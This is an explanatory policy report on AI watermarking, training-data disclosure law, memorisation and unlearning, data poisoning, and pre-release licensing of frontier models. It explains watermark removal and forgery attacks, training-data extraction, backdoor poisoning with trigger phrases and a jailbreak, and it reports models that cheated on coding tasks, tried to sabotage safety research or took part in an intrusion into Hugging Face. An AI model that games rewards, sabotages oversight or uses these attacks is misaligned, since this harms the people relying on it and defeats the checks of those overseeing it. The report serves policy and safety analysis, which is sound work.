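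The signature proves who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed, but not that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a fake image on a high-quality screen will produce a correctly signed photograph. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its cameras' signatures after a photographer found that a multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed version of an image the camera had never taken.

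Metadata is also easy to lose. It is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata. The EU code therefore also calls for a watermark, which is part of the content itself.

### A watermark made of word choices

Text watermarks rely on how a language model writes, which is by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one in a random draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known scheme in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" set and a "red" set. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes at every step, so no word is always green.

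Before the draw, the program gives the green tokens a small advantage. If they have a combined chance of 50%, multiplying their weight by 7/3 raises it to 70%. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might give "grey" and "overcast" nearly equal chances, so the advantage can decide which one is chosen. "Sugary" would remain very unlikely even if it were green. When a single red token has a 99% chance, the same advantage raises the green tokens' combined chance only from 1% to about 2.3%. Factual passages and computer code often have only one likely next token, so they carry a weaker mark than an essay does.

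To check a text, a detector with the key recreates each split and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. The detection score is:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

g is the number of green words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of words expected to be green by chance. (Real detectors count tokens, but we use words for simplicity.) The numerator is the surplus of green words, and the denominator is how much the number of green words usually varies by chance.

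With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, ordinary writing should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. A text with 140 has a z-score of 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, which would occur by chance in roughly one in 100 million texts. A text with 110 has a z-score of about 1.4, which would occur by chance in roughly one in twelve. A detector that flagged only texts above z = 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000.

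A short text can have the same share of green words as a long one and still not provide enough evidence of a watermark. If 70% of the words are green and γ = 0.5, the formula reduces to z = 0.4√T, which gives a score of 2.8 for 50 words, 4.0 for 100 and 5.7 for 200.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A key and the preceding words supply the randomness used to choose each word, so the method doesn't favour one set of words overall. The detector checks whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its tests, and the watermark doesn't identify the user.

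Both methods work by influencing the random draw that picks each word. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control the draw. A program that fills in the name on a form letter makes no such draw, and a person has no table of probabilities to adjust. A very patient author could follow a secret list of green words, but no legislature could expect that of authors in general. The text watermark is therefore specific to AI. Film studios and photo agencies, however, used invisible marks in pictures to trace copies long before image generators existed, so those marks are not specific to AI.

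### Editing, reposting and forged marks

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark gradually. Suppose someone takes 100 watermarked words, 70 of them green, and adds 100 of her own, of which about 50 will be green by chance. The combined text has 120 green words and a score of 2.8, too low for a detector that requires 4. If she paraphrases until only 55% of the words are green, the detector will need about 1,600 words to reach that threshold. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, detection required 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

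Deliberate attacks can remove or forge watermarks. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich spent less than $50 on queries to a watermarked model and learned enough about its pattern to do both, with an average success rate above 80%. They tested schemes related to the green-list method, so the figure may not hold for every system now in use. Forgery is more worrying than removal because someone could add a watermark to a rival's genuine statement and then claim it was AI-generated. Image watermarks have done little better. In a contest at a machine-learning conference the same year, the winning team removed 95.7% of the invisible watermarks with little damage to the images.

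Even a genuine mark shows only that a model handled the text. If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the watermark, although the story is hers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can also trigger a detection, while Anthropic says that a few corrections usually leave too little to detect. A university that treated a detected mark as proof of cheating would sometimes punish students who used a model only to translate or tidy up their own work.

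Most readers can't check text for watermarks themselves. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers a free public checker for files, but it limits watermark detection to regulators, journalists, researchers, similar groups and some businesses. The EU code allows such limits because detecting marks in text is less reliable. Each company also has its own key, so a journalist with an anonymous document might have to try several detectors. The code's signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together in some way.

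For images and video, the weak point has been the platforms. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in a larger test that year that platforms had correctly labelled only 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members by early 2026, so a lack of companies supporting the standard does not explain the low figures.

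These tests came before the EU's marking duty, which should lead to more content being marked. But the duty won't require platforms to display the marks, and the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. California will go further in January. Its governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks in September, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

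### What readers do with a label

Even a label that isn't removed is useful only if it changes what people believe. In a study published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated a headline as less accurate if it was labelled AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. Labelling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much. Requiring labels on AI text could therefore make readers doubt accurate reporting, which is a good reason for the EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed.

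Labels seem to be less effective against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of those given a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far readers' views moved. This may be because readers can judge an argument on its merits, whereas they have to take a headline on trust. Whatever the reason, labels are a poor defence against large volumes of persuasive propaganda.

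Labelling only some items can also make the unlabelled ones seem more credible. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with warnings and 36.2% of those without. The warnings were about accuracy, not AI, but people who get used to labels on AI images may start to treat every unlabelled image as a photograph, which would benefit a forger who removes the label.

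### Old harms and uncooperative forgers

By the replacement test, these laws address old harms that AI increases. Fraudsters impersonated company directors by letter and telephone long before they could do it on video. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the colleagues he saw were all deepfakes. Forgers have pasted women's faces onto pornographic photographs for decades, but doing it convincingly took skill and time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that users of the chatbot Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

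A mark on AI output would have done little in either case. Fraudsters can download an open model and run it without a watermark, and the Arup employee had no reason to run a detector on what looked like a video call with colleagues. A woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

Labels and watermarks work best against unintended or low-effort deception. A satirical video can lose its context when it is reposted, and a visible label that survives would restore some of that context. Many people who post AI images for clicks won't bother to remove a watermark. Developers can also use watermarks to keep their own models' output out of later training data.

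### Proving that a photograph is genuine

The alternative is to mark what is real. News photographers want to keep a mark that identifies a picture as genuine, whereas forgers want to remove one that identifies it as fake. If viewers came to expect a signed record with any important photograph, they could be suspicious of an image without one, whether it was forged with an AI model, with Photoshop or by hand. A signed date would also help with the common trick of posting a real picture of an old war as news of a current one, which AI labels can't address because the picture isn't AI-generated.

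According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's laws together have AI developers mark their content as "fake", camera makers mark theirs as "real", and large platforms show both marks. The camera requirement doesn't start until 2028, and people will keep their old phones for years after that. Until photographs marked as "real" are common, a missing mark will be very weak evidence that a photograph is fake.

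Signing authentic content also faces more lasting objections. A witness who films police violence on a cheap phone should not be presumed a liar because the phone can't sign the video. A witness whose phone can sign it may fear that the record will help the police find her. C2PA allows people to leave out their names, but a time and place may be enough to identify them. The approach also doesn't extend well to writing. A newspaper can sign an article to prove that it published it, but no signature can show that a person chose the words. A watermark on AI output, though weak, may be the only technical signal available for text.

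### Laws against the harmful use

A legislature can also punish what someone does with a fake, regardless of how they made it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID, which would have applied equally to a human impressionist. A jury acquitted him of state charges in 2025. Both cases relied on older laws and were possible only because investigators found Kramer, which a watermark that doesn't identify the user would not have made easier.

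Broad laws against political deepfakes conflict with free speech protections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against materially deceptive election content because it violated the First Amendment. Another California law, which required large platforms to block such content, was struck down because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Fraud laws largely avoid the free speech problem because they require a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, and a parody is not such a scheme.

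A law against sexual images published without consent can cover AI fakes without being specific to AI. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real photographs as well as realistic fakes made with AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", which includes Photoshop. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the victim doesn't need to prove which tool was used or whether the image is fake.

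Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general-purpose systems too if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for large companies, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark output. The EU acknowledges in the same regulation that the conduct may already be a crime, and prosecutors can still pursue it under criminal law.

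The harm predates AI, but there is a practical reason to regulate the AI system as well as the culprit. One provider can prevent millions of images by training its model to refuse, while the police would have to find the users one at a time. Image editors can also block some uses. Photoshop has blocked scans of many banknotes since 2003 by recognising features of the notes, but a photograph of a clothed woman has no feature that shows what the user intends to do with it. A generative system must receive a request for a nude image before it can make one, so the provider has a chance to refuse.

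## Records of what a model was trained on

The EU and California require AI companies to mark what their models produce and to publish a record of the data used to train them. Some problems with training data are older than machine learning, such as companies copying books without permission or collecting people's personal details. A model may also repeat a phone number it was never meant to keep, or misbehave because someone tampered with a few of its training documents. Lawmakers designed the current records mainly for copyright holders and consumers, who need different information from someone looking for a safety fault.

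### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including free models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticised the Commission for settling for broad ranges.

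For each medium, such as text or video, the provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used. If the provider collected material from the web, it must name its crawlers (the programs that download the pages) and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed data, it only has to tick a box for each medium, because the rights holders already know about the deal. The provider must also describe its use of customers' data, name the models that produced any synthetic training data, and explain how it removed illegal content. It doesn't have to list individual works, and the EU's AI Office will not check whether a particular work was used.

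New models have needed a summary of their training data since August 2, 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The maximum fine for not providing a summary is the same as for failing to mark AI output.

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022, whatever the developer's size, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model also counts as a developer. Developers must provide a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law exempts systems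 whose sole purpose is flying aircraft, which suggests that safety is not its main aim. California's attorney general has defended it as help for consumers choosing between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the law does not require developers to report on bias, the subject of New York's hiring audits.

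### How developers have complied

OpenAI's California disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all of its systems in five short paragraphs. It states that the company uses public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and that some of this data may be under copyright. Anthropic's disclosure is longer and goes through the twelve topics in order. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the two and finds that neither names any datasets. That may be lawful, since the statute doesn't define "high-level".

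Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law contains no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

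Compliance in Europe started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries in a January search, one of which may not have been meant as a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Most of these companies published summaries once the AI Office could fine them. The researchers' live tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. It also reports that the AI Office is investigating.

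OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers one of its newest models, shows how much a company can leave out of a completed form. The table compares some of the template's questions with OpenAI's answers.

| Required by the template | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version |
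| Most relevant domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" |
| Whether the company has licences from rights holders | Neither yes nor no, but a third box marked "Other" |
| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Measures against illegal content | Screening that "may include" filters, keyword rules and matching against known files |

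Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, so nobody can look up which pages the model was trained on without knowing the version. The crawling dates in the summary don't help much either. They run from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in 2015 and its California disclosure gives about 2018 as the start of data collection. Presumably the earlier pages came from someone else's archive.

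*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, reported that no provider, including OpenAI, had named the websites it crawled. The lab gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's and Meta's models score about the same. These grades are stricter than the law because the lab treats optional fields as required. They also measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much the public learns. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, gets top marks for usefulness partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data.

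### Books, pirated and bought

Copyright holders have good reason to want more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million digital books from pirate libraries, and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

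That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete or retrain any model. The ruling came from a single trial judge, and other courts may rule differently on training. In this case, though, training on a bought copy or a pirated copy of the same book would have produced the same parameters, and only the pirated copy exposed the company to damages.

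A company that built the same library for its staff to read would have faced the same claim, so by the replacement test this is a general problem, and ordinary copyright law dealt with it. A public record could still have helped, because an author can't sue over a copy she doesn't know about, and much of the detail about the pirate libraries came out only through the lawsuit. AB 2013's question about whether data was "purchased or licensed" is the right one, but a company with thousands of datasets can answer "some" without saying which.

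Collecting personal data is also an old practice with its own law. Data brokers were compiling files on people from public records decades ago, and European and Californian privacy law give people a right to know what a company holds on them. Those rights have not worked well for training data. When researchers at two Californian universities sent right-to-know requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, none of the replies addressed the question about training, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The companies could have searched their datasets for a name, though finding out what personal data a trained model retains is much harder.

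### What a model keeps

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word. Nobody tells it to store the passage. Training rewards accurate prediction, and when the same passage turns up hundreds of times, the parameters can shift until each next token is nearly certain. The chance of producing the whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

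A model is likely to reproduce a whole passage only if it has learned it almost perfectly. If the model has a 99% chance of producing each of 50 tokens correctly, it will complete the passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure is 0.5%, and at 50% it is less than one in a thousand trillion.

Some training data can be recovered from the model itself. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, including real people's contact details. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages copied from its training data. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised most other books far less, probably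 because fewer people quote them online.

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, so the number of copies of each document is one of the most useful things a record could contain. Neither the EU nor California requires records to include it.

### Deleting a person from a model

European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. In a database, an engineer can delete the person's row. A model stores what it learned from that data in parameters that it also uses for everything else, so there is no separate row to delete.

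Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only sure method is to retrain the model from the beginning without that data, which for a large model could cost many millions of dollars per request. A cheaper approach is to split the data into, say, twenty parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. But twenty small models usually perform worse than one large one.

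Most research therefore looks for shortcuts. The simplest reverses the training step, replacing θ with θ + η∇L(θ) for the unwanted passage, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Doing this too much damages the model's other abilities, while doing it too little may only hide the information. Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in 2024 and found that the models retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. When the researchers rounded the parameters to save memory, as many people do to run a model on cheap hardware, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid much of it.

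In practice, companies control what a model says. OpenAI's California disclosure offers to remove certain personal information "from ChatGPT responses", which is a narrower promise than removing it from the model. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to repeat personal data picked up in training, even when a user asks. The law treats people similarly. An employee who leaves a hospital can't delete what she remembers about the patients, so the hospital relies on her duty to keep it confidential. But privacy law never had to treat her memory as one of the hospital's records. Nor can anyone copy her memory and remove her sense of duty, whereas anyone can download an open model and remove its restrictions. Leaking personal data is an old harm, but deletion fails as a remedy for a company's own product only when that product is a learned system.

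US regulators have sometimes taken the blunter step of making a company delete whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. That works for one small company's product, but a regulator would hesitate to order a company to delete a model with hundreds of millions of users just to remove one person's phone number.

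### The effect of 250 documents

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen phrase. The model behaves normally until someone types the phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They gave some of the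 smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is low for text the model predicts well and high for nonsense, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

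The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked about as well on it. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of that model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Reaching 0.1% of the tokens would have taken roughly 155,000 documents. Almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web, though the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect them.

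Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that was easy to measure and did little harm. They also tested a more dangerous one by fine-tuning an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually better guarded than the web. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models.

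Saboteurs can also put backdoors in conventional software. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer project hid one in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux computers. An engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, traced the delay to the tool, and found malicious code that others could then study and remove. A poisoned model has no such code, and a person who had read 250 strange pages among millions would not start talking nonsense on hearing a phrase, so this kind of poisoning is unique to AI.

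### Would a better summary reveal a safety fault?

Even a perfectly completed EU template could fail to reveal poisoned documents. A developer that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets would have to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens, which is more than the entire training set of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The poisoned documents could be in a dataset a thousand times smaller. The list of domains wouldn't help much either, because an attacker could spread 250 pages across 250 websites or edit pages on a respected site such as Wikipedia. The list would include Wikipedia but wouldn't show which edits the developer had collected.

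A complete list of works would satisfy most rights holders, since a novelist can search it for her own titles, but a safety investigator doesn't know what to search for. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Whether an example does harm can also depend on its context. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code when users had asked for ordinary help began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The effect almost disappeared when the users' requests asked for insecure code, even though a list of the code files would be identical in both cases.

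A good summary would still help somewhat with safety. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset behind several image generators. They could do this because anyone could download the dataset's list of links, and the public knew which models had used it. This kind of check works for faults that an investigator can recognise in a single item. The template's question about illegal content also matters for safety. The AI Accountability Lab noted in August that xAI's answer for Grok didn't mention removing child abuse material.

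The field on synthetic data may be even more useful. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues made one model favor owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second model came to favor owls too. Harmful behavior could spread the same way, so it is useful to know that GPT-5.6 produced some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 is a family of models, and the summary doesn't specify which of them produced the data or what the data contained.

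### A record made for safety

An investigator who finds a backdoor needs to trace the behaviour back to the training data that caused it. The developer should record each document's source, the date it was collected, the number of copies and when in training it was used. The developer should also save copies of the model at intervals during training. If a behaviour is absent from one copy and present in the next, the investigator has to search only the data used between them.

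The record should include a hash of each document, like those used to detect altered photographs. Some datasets are only lists of links. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace the pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. A hash made when the list was compiled would reveal the switch. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for ten billion documents would take about 320 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

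Records of later training stages need more detail, because a small number of examples can have a large effect there. Records of synthetic data should include the exact model that generated it and the prompts used. Records of training by reward should include the tasks, the scoring rules and any cheating that the developer noticed. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that Anthropic's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks, and which then tried to sabotage safety research. OpenAI needed its own training records to trace the habits behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and nothing in the EU template would have required it to publish them.

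Most of this record should stay confidential. A public version would show attackers which sites the developer trusts and what its filters miss, and would give rivals the kind of training-data information that xAI is suing to protect. Illinois's auditors could read the record on the developer's premises, and a state investigating an incident could demand the relevant part, without requiring a longer public summary.

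A training record kept for safety conflicts with the interests that the public summaries serve. An investigator looking for poisoned data needs the documents themselves, but an author may want her pirated book destroyed and a private person may want her details erased. The developer could delete a document and keep its hash. If the same document later turned up elsewhere, an investigator could use the hash to prove that the model had trained on it, but no one could recover a poisoned page from its hash if the page had vanished from the web.

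## Pre-release review and licensing of the most capable models

Training records help explain a model's behaviour after something has gone wrong. Governments act earlier with medicines and aircraft, which need official permission before anyone can sell them. In 2026 the US government also began reviewing the most capable AI models before release, mostly in secret and without a new law.

### The June order and the export controls

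In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A bank or a water company with early access could find and fix its own security flaws before criminals got the same model. The order calls the framework voluntary and states that it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement.

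According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have allowed 90 days of access, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed version also gave the Secretary of Commerce a role.

On June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users.

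The directive gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had told the company about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in getting access restored, but officials had provided no written account to compare with its own.

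Hacking is much older than AI, but this trigger, a jailbreak, was unique to AI because a developer can't patch a jailbreak the way it would patch a hole in ordinary software. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases. A medicines regulator would have the same problem if it withdrew every drug with a side effect.

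Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as RANE (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

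The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

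### The dispute over licensing

Just Security argued that the June order created no licensing system and that the president could not lawfully create one without a statute. The first claim is right. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which the order does not mention, under a power Congress had already given it for other goods.

Critics on the left and the right focused instead on the order's effect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime and cites the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

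For the few companies that make the strongest closed models, this works much like a licence, but without the features that make a licence tolerable, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a clear right of appeal. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. Those cases are hypothetical, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with security. Because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't easily tell a justified withdrawal from a vindictive one, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the June withdrawal may have been legitimate.

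### California's plans and Amodei's proposals

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants public and compulsory standards. In September he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which appeared on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so the legislature and his successor will decide how much of this becomes law.

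Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30 (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause but thinks AI companies now need to slow down. Under his proposals, a company would assess a model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training, internal use or public release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than a federal law.

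| | Federal framework | California's recommendations | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use but unpublished | Not yet law | Outline for a federal law |
| Who does the testing | Government | Independent bodies | Government or licensed outsiders, with evaluators inside each company |
| Power to stop a model | None in the order; export controls in June | Emergency shutdown | Block release, training or internal use |
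| AI that builds better AI | Not in the order | The state could cap it | A wait before a new model can help |

Congress may take up some of these ideas. Democrats will control both houses from January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have called for a bill, though the White House may resist it.

### Hacking, weapons and AI that builds AI

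AI increases the danger that people will get help with weapons or hacking, but that danger existed before AI. The risk that a model will act against its developer's intent because of something it learned in training is unique to AI, as the section on California's incident reports explained.

AI that helps build its successor is only partly a new problem. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and programmers use existing software to write new software. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data to models that design their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. Writing data-filtering code is ordinary automation, but full recursive self-improvement is unique to AI, because conventional software can't invent its own replacement, and human researchers take decades to train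 their successors and can't copy themselves.

A review before release is badly timed for both dangers unique to AI. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so a requirement to license it before sale would have applied too late or not at all. A model can also help build its successor without leaving the company. The June order's tests cover only hacking, and its period of access ends when a model is released to outside partners. The California and Amodei proposals at least apply to what happens inside a developer.

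Amodei's main measure against runaway self-improvement would require developers to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod that slows a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The wait might slow AI development by less than the year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might gain. Using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,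 gives a similar estimate of three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all office work, but this also comes from the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lifland supports the wait, wants a longer one, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research while the US negotiates with China.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

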